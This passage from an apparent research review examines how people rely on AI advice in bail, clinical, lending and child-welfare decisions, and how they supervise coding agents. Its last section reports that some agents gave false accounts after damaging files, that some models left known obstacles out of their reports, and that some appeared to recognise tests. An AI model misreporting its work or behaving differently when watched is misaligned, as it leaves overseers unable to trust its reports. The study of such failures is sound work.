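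The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see the score and in 24.5% when the judge did. Showing the score reduced disagreements by a little under a fifth.

To find out whether this improved decisions, the researchers had to deal with the same selective labels problem as lenders, because nobody sees how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 700 who stay out of trouble, and with the score, 680. Nobody knows how many would have stayed out of trouble if the judge had released everyone, but because the groups were randomly assigned, that number should be about the same in both. So with the score, the judge must have required bail from about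 20 more people who did not need it. The researchers can count directly how many released defendants were rearrested.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. They could only estimate a range for how the score would have done alone, because it never decided cases that way in the trial. Even so, they concluded that following it in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white defendants. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each defendant.

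Unlike the dermatologists who ignored an AI's diagnoses, this judge would probably have made worse decisions by accepting more advice.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges made the initial decision from written files without a hearing. The judges were harsher than the score. When they did not see it, they required cash bail from about 80% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and when they did see it, from 72%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks bail is. The more harmful Imai and colleagues assumed it to be, the more often decisions made with the score were better than those made without it.

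The score changed decisions only slightly in both trials. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, similarly concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### When officials disagree about values

A judge can believe a score completely and still reject its recommendation. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will be rearrested if released, and let ℓ be the harm of unnecessary bail relative to the harm of a release that ends in a rearrest. Releasing the defendant has an expected loss of *p*, and requiring bail has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)ℓ. The judge should therefore require bail only if

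*p* > ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

If a judge thinks unnecessary bail is as bad as a mistaken release, ℓ is 1 and her threshold for requiring bail is a 50% risk. If another judge thinks unnecessary bail is only a quarter as bad as a mistaken release, his threshold is 20%. When the score puts a defendant's risk at 30%, the first judge should release the defendant and the second should require bail, even though both trust the score equally. Measuring trust by counting departures from the recommendation would make one of them look distrustful.

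Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the score, varying how bad they considered unnecessary bail relative to a wrongful release, from 0.01 to 100 times as bad. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio tested.

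The score may also be a poor guide to setting bail because it predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, not how bail would change that. Imai and colleagues point out that some defendants will stay out of trouble whatever the judge decides, while others will be rearrested either way. Bail prevents a crime in some of the remaining cases and leads to one in others. Two defendants can therefore have the same high score even though bail would stop only one of them from reoffending. A judge who treats them differently may have a good reason, but she cannot observe which group a defendant belongs to, and her guess may be a worse guide than the score.

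Officials may also have legal or moral reasons to depart from a recommendation. The law may require them to consider something the score leaves out, or they may object to a factor it uses, as participants in Chan's lending experiment apparently did.

Not every override based on values is defensible, however. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants who favoured applicants of their own nationality were also acting on their preferences, and an official who did the same could be breaking the law. An official who overrides a system because they weigh the harms differently still has to defend that choice, whereas one who misjudges the risk needs better information.

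Researchers can distinguish under-trust from disagreement about values by asking officials for both their decision and their own estimate of the risk, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did with loan specialists. If an official's estimate matches a reliable score but she still rejects its recommendation, the disagreement is probably about values. If her estimate is far from the score, she may be giving the score too little weight, or she may have information it leaves out. A bail decision alone does not reveal the judge's estimate, so researchers cannot make this distinction by counting how often judges depart from a score.

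### Whether the public can stand in for professionals

Identifying an aircraft has a correct answer, so disagreement about values matters less. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simulated version of this task, with help from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public sample was suitable because there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform differently.

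A later experiment casts doubt on that assumption. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Participants identified the target, saw the advice and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the researchers did not assign training at random, and the survey respondents had answered in 2023 or earlier, when fewer people had experience with AI.

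| Study | Participants | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | Old court files |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public, then civil servants | Hypothetical |
| Selten and colleagues | Police officers | Simulated |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human-resources and banking professionals | Simulated, with small payments |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Judge in Wisconsin | Real |
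| Imai and colleagues | Judges in Utah | Real |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Members of the public | Simulated |
| Kahn and colleagues | Military cadets | Simulated |

In the two cases where researchers compared the public with officials or future officers, the public showed more bias. Experiments on the public may therefore exaggerate how badly officials use AI, although two comparisons are too few to establish a rule. The judges in the bail trials made real decisions but used a simple formula, while the law students used a language model but their answers did not affect anyone's debt. Neither kind of experiment shows how an official would use a language model's advice when a real person's money or liberty is at stake.

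## Records of AI advice in working clinics, lenders and agencies

Records from working institutions can show how often people encounter an AI's mistakes at work and what happens afterwards to the patient, borrower or defendant. However, they seldom include the answer the user gave before seeing the AI's advice, which is needed to calculate RAIR and RSR, and in many cases nobody establishes the right answer.

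### An automatic check on clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who complete three years of study and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In early 2024, Penda gave the officers a language model that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. Penda then rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, so that GPT-4o checked their notes automatically. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark means there is advice the clinician can open. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

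NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case where the advice helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong the rest of the time.

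*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's rollout between January and April 2025. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse the results. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. For the other clinicians, the tool silently recorded the alerts it would have raised, so the researchers could see how often clinicians would have fixed a problem without an alert.

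At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians who were supposed to see the alerts and among those who saw none. Many in the first group may never have considered the advice, so this may not be the severe under-reliance it appears to be. The system was slow, red alerts did not always appear, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. The log looks the same whether a clinician never saw an alert, closed it unread, or read it and disagreed.

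Penda made the tool faster and, from March, coached clinicians and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with visible alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% in the group with visible alerts, and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or to write notes that did not trigger alerts.

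Measuring clinicians by how many alerts they leave unresolved can also encourage over-reliance, because following a wrong alert improves their score as much as following a correct one. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes showed the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Switching to pills might have cleared the alert but would not have helped the patient.

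### Fewer errors in the notes

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. From March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), or one fewer in every 18 visits. They also found 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance.

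The physicians' ratings also show how much a clinician could infer from the colour of the final alert:

| Final alert for that part of the visit | Diagnostic error rate | Treatment error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative, but the treatment was wrong in a third of the visits marked green. The table combines visits with visible and hidden alerts, so it does not show whether seeing a green mark made clinicians less careful. If seeing green did make them less careful, the tool would have caused errors of omission as well as preventing other mistakes.

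The error rates are uncertain. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was only 23% of the way from chance to perfect. The physicians also saw only the notes, and clinicians with visible alerts wrote longer ones, so a clinician who gave the same care but recorded it more fully could have appeared to make fewer errors. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, 22%, possibly because clinicians had learned to write notes that a similar model would approve.

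About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with visible alerts and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Patients who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). A clinician who judged her prescribing by whether patients went elsewhere would therefore misjudge when to overrule the AI.

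Penda's safety reports included two patients whose deaths the alerts might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group whose alerts were hidden. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw that alert. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the AI's advice had caused harm, but they reviewed only 12 reports.

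### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

A separate trial began in Penda's clinics four days after the rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

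The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI help and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without. Yet after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

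The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at clinics with many AI-group patients, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

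| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it appears to increase them when the clinics' figures are combined. Agweyu and colleagues do not give this explanation. The adjustment also accounts for differences between clinicians, so a few with many patients and unusually high failure rates could have contributed too.

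The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit, because the confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. News coverage could give readers different impressions of the result. NPR reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, while University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw percentages. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. One of them told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

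The panel reviewing the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group, as in the rollout. But the researchers found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as antibiotic use in patients with a fever, so some of the gain may have been in how clinicians wrote up their decisions. Another explanation is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used the tool during the rollout, and anything they learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

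### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Wrong advice was much more common in the experiments with planted errors.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. An experiment that let clinicians only accept or reject the advice would not have recorded partial adherence, the most common response.

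The panel found the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This figure covers decisions to follow the advice as well as decisions not to, so it does not measure how often clinicians wrongly ignored good advice. Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so they followed the advice fully or partly in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified cases. They followed it fully in only 195 cases overall, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions involved following it in part. Since most of the advice was sound, the panel may have objected mainly to what these clinicians left out, but the totals do not prove this.

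The totals do set limits on how often clinicians ignored sound advice completely. The panel rated 918 alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians rejected at least 150 of those, even if they also rejected all 82 of the others. They ignored between 16% and 25% of sound red alerts, which is clear under-reliance, though far less than the 71.6% figure suggests.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

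*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which AI and radiologists together did better than radiologists alone. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI scored each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

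Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The total includes cancers found at screening and those diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The rate of later diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

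These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The increase in cancers found at screening was much larger than the fall in later diagnoses, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

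The trial measured the performance of the whole system, not how well radiologists judged the AI's marks. They may have overlooked cancers that the AI did not mark, as readers did in the British eye-tracking study, and still found more cancers overall because of its correct marks. The AI also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so part of its benefit did not depend on whether radiologists trusted it.

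### When loan officers improved on the AI

Lenders can use profit to compare a loan officer's decisions with an AI's. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The lender had let its AI decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought loan officers back as it looked for a broader range of customers. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

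On average, officers lent 27% more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates and over longer terms. Their loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But their changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans. Averaged across loans, the officers' contribution was only 0.2% of the amount lent.

Chen and colleagues then compared loans made under different conditions. The table converts their results into percentage points of the amount lent:

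| Condition | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer noted family support for the borrower | +0.46 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer made the decision at the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer made the decision around a holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.70 |
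| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Loan officers added the most value when they learned something that was not in the AI's data, such as whether a borrower's children would help with repayments. This supports the finding from Costello and colleagues' experiment that discretion helps when the lender has private information. Favouritism and pressure to approve loans made officers' decisions worse, but neither has much to do with trust in the AI.

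Chen and colleagues treat two of these conditions as signs of algorithm aversion, but they did not measure officers' attitudes. An officer who asks for financial statements that the AI has already processed may distrust it, or may just be checking carefully. Whether a borrower has other loans is even weaker evidence of the officer's attitude. Chen and colleagues reason that the AI handles these complicated cases better, so an officer who overrides it must be undervaluing it. But the officer could recognise that the AI is better and still misjudge a difficult case. The links with busy hours and holidays suggest fatigue, but the researchers did not measure that either.

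In July 2024, the lender began to evaluate officers on their default rates as well as the number of loans they approved. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, and hometown ties did less damage. But the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion and fatigue grew. Perhaps officers who were more accountable for defaults wanted to rely on their own judgement, even when the AI's was better. Other conditions may also have changed during the year, so the new evaluation rule may not have caused these changes.

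The profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical because the lender never offered them. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on those terms. Much of the officers' advantage came from lending more, which paid off because nearly all borrowers eventually repaid the principal. Lending more could have lost money if fewer had repaid. The records also omit rejected applications, which privacy law prevented the lender from keeping.

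### Child-welfare workers who received wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, in the US, created something close to an experiment in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases, based on the chance that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, investigation was "mandatory" unless a supervisor approved an exception. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, which made some scores too high and others too low.

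*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers clearly used the tool. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory, up from 58%.

However, the workers also used their own judgment. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool displayed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had wrongly placed in that category. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. In this range, investigators later opened a case or provided other services for more than half of the families they visited whose risk the tool had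 underestimated, compared with 15% of the other families they visited. This suggests that the workers had noticed real problems.

The workers probably caught errors because they heard the original call and could look up the correct records, which gave them information that the faulty calculation had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might do worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test these explanations because nobody had varied the conditions.

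The corrected score is also only a better estimate of risk, and does not establish whether a family should have been investigated. Investigating a family with a wrongly high score may have been sensible if the caller described something alarming. The 57% is therefore not an over-reliance rate, although it does show that workers often investigated when the tool wrongly recommended it.

### Judges who overrode risk scores

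Judges also have information that a risk score leaves out, but many seem to use it badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The researchers dealt with the selective labels problem by using the court's random assignment of cases to judges.

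According to *Man and Machine*, the better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. The study covered 62 judges, and its description of the better ones is based on about six. The finding may still help explain why the judge in Wisconsin appeared to do better than the score there. The two algorithms differ, but a court with one judge may also happen to have a good one.

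Judges' overrides can also differ between groups of defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports earlier research in which Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. As a result, a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities in release. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score, but they also departed from recommendations that would have lengthened young people's sentences. The tool counted youth as a sign of risk, so a judge could accept its prediction and still think a young person deserved a shorter sentence.

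*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia's risk assessment tool changed sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. *Man and Machine* takes this as evidence against the fear that officials gradually stop thinking for themselves. This is reassuring about the average judge, but some judges could still have come to follow every recommendation.

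Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame, not because they believe it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that judges could release more people because some of the blame would fall on the recommendation if something went wrong.

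Elections can push judges in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. Court logs from those weeks would show judges relying more on the algorithm, even if their trust in it had not changed.

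## Logs and interviews on supervising agents that act

The clinicians, loan officers and judges in these records all saw the AI's output before anything happened to a patient, borrower or defendant, but someone who supervises an AI agent may see its output only afterwards.

Suppose a benefits office could have an agent review 200 claims and suspend payments to people who no longer qualify. The official in charge first decides whether to delegate the task. If she does, she may approve the agent's plan or its individual steps, watch it work, and read its report at the end. She can trust it too much or too little at each stage.

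| Stage | Too much trust | Too little trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating | Letting the agent suspend payments when it often misreads income records | Reviewing claims by hand that the agent would have got right |
| Approving | Approving a suspension without opening the claim | Refusing sound steps |
| Watching | Looking away while it applies last year's income limit | Stopping it over an unfamiliar but correct step |
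| Reading the report | Believing that it reviewed every claim when some files would not open | Redoing the whole review despite good evidence that it was sound |

Most of the evidence on these stages comes from software development and games.

### Delegating before seeing an answer

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured delegation and the use of advice in the same people. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Over 24 matches, the teams made 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

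In the delegation rounds, a moderator read out progressively easier clues, and the first player to buzz had to answer. An AI could buzz and answer without its teammates seeing the answer first. If it was wrong, the whole team lost its chance at the question and could lose points. A team could "mute" an AI to stop it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

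Gor and colleagues compared each muting with the best possible moment, identified afterwards from the full record. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best time in 9%. Players usually had to see the AI fail before they had a reason to mute it, so muting late does not always mean that a team trusted it too much. Eight of the nine teams still scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs active. The early mutings were larger mistakes than the late ones, coming on average 9.8 questions too soon in a 20-question game.

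In the advice rounds, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct AI answer (an RAIR of about 96%) and gave up 1.7% of their own right answers for wrong AI answers (an RSR of about 98%). The dermatologists tested by Küper and colleagues also answered first, but their RAIR was 10%. One likely reason for the gap is that the quiz teams had no answer, or little confidence in it, about half the time, so they had less reason to stick with their first answer.

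Teams did worse when one AI supported their mistake and the other was right, keeping their wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Given the low overall rate, such cases can have made up no more than about 6% of the chances to use correct advice.

The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the teams' first answers and 59.4% for an AI picked at random. The question writers deliberately combined things that people find hard with things that AIs find hard, so most workplaces would probably see a smaller gain.

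The error rates for delegation and advice have different denominators, so they cannot be compared directly. But these players were very good at judging an answer they could see and much worse at deciding when to let an AI answer without seeing its answer first. They could also make the two decisions separately, because a muted AI still offered suggestions in the advice rounds.

### Approving plans and steps

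Many agents ask for permission before they act. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show over-reliance. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. In the earlier example of a check that costs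 50, catching 13.6% of errors instead of 80% would reduce the average saving from 80 to 13.6, which is less than the check costs.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. However, the danger was evident from the commands themselves. The official in the benefits office may know that a routine-looking suspension is wrong for a particular claimant, and the experiment did not test whether a classifier could notice that.

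Users seem to examine plans more closely than individual steps. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan may be easier to judge because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants. Some users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than found a mistake. Reviewing a plan carefully doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

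Failures of approval also appear in public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 such reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest covered demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused any. User review played a part in 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act with automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests.

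In 31 cases, some of which also involved automatic approval, users could not tell from the request what would happen if they approved it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Reading such a request more carefully would not have given the user more information. Zhong and colleagues also found that the model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, so user review was the least common of the three causes.

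These counts do not show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a small error, and they cannot report damage they never noticed.

### Watching the work

For *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about why they stop checking its work. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time and when the AI had done well before. Several approved commands or told the agent to fix a problem without evaluating what it did, then looked only at whether the final result seemed to work. One watched YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background.

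Some users knew they were not checking, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realised this only when something went visibly wrong. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Leaving a low-stakes task unchecked can be sensible, but these users sometimes stopped checking without deciding to.

The same researchers then ran an experiment to measure how often people miss an agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

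Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking supervisors how sure they are would reveal little about whether they had missed something. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although the repair accounts for some of the difference.

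More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that knowing the rules on benefits would help a benefits official supervise an agent more than having used many agents would.

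A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants also improved over the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Seeing their results halfway through may have taught them to look harder, but practice could also explain the improvement.

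Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one. They may have been reading the code or thinking about the requirements. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could mistake careful supervision for neglect.

### Reading the agent's own report

When an agent finishes, its supervisor often has little to go on except the agent's own account of the work, which can be incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models, released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

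In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) relays that the models left out obstacles they knew about. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the results may understate how often they leave out obstacles in ordinary use.

An invented example shows why such omissions matter even if the work itself gets no worse. Suppose two agents each review 100 claims and cannot open a necessary file in ten of them. The first mentions eight of these problems, so it reports 92 claims as complete when two of them (2.2%) are not. The second mentions only four, so it reports 96 as complete when six (6.3%) are not. A claim that the second agent reports as complete is therefore almost three times as likely to be incomplete. An official who learned from the first agent how much to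 trust such reports would trust the second too much, and she would find no sign of the problem in the reports themselves.

Zhong and colleagues examined real reports of damaged files. Where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Just after erasing a file, one agent stated that no problems had occurred. These cases all come from reports of failures, so they do not show how often agents misreport their work in general. They do suggest that an agent's report is least useful when something has gone wrong, which is when its supervisor most needs it.

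### Whether oversight shrinks or changes form

Anthropic's records of Claude Code suggest that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports that, in the company's February 2026 study, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the summary reposted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop reviewing every action and step in when needed, which would mean they oversee the agent differently rather than less.

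The figures also fit less favourable explanations. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent longer pieces of work. If their turns last 1.8 times as long, interrupting 9% of them instead of 5% would mean the same number of interruptions per minute. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another repost, includes Anthropic's caveat that users may partly have been changing a default setting to suit their preferences. The published figures do not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

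Logs from after August 2026 will be even harder to interpret. Turning on automatic approval was a choice before then, but a user who starts in auto mode may just have left the setting alone.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents weaken human oversight. An agent produces more material than anyone can follow and repeatedly asks for approval, so the supervisor's attention declines. Because she does less of the work herself, she also gradually loses the skills she would need to step in. Developers may then train new models on her hasty approvals, which would favour work that is easy to approve over work that is correct.

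Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. They accept that better explanations and logs would help but don't think these would solve the problem, since a tired supervisor may not read them.

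Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and present no new data. Their claim that attention declines has the most support here, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. The claim about lost skills is much less certain. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees reported getting rusty at programming, but in their experiment people who often delegated work to agents fixed silent defects about as often as those who did not. With 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it did not follow anyone over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training only as a possibility.

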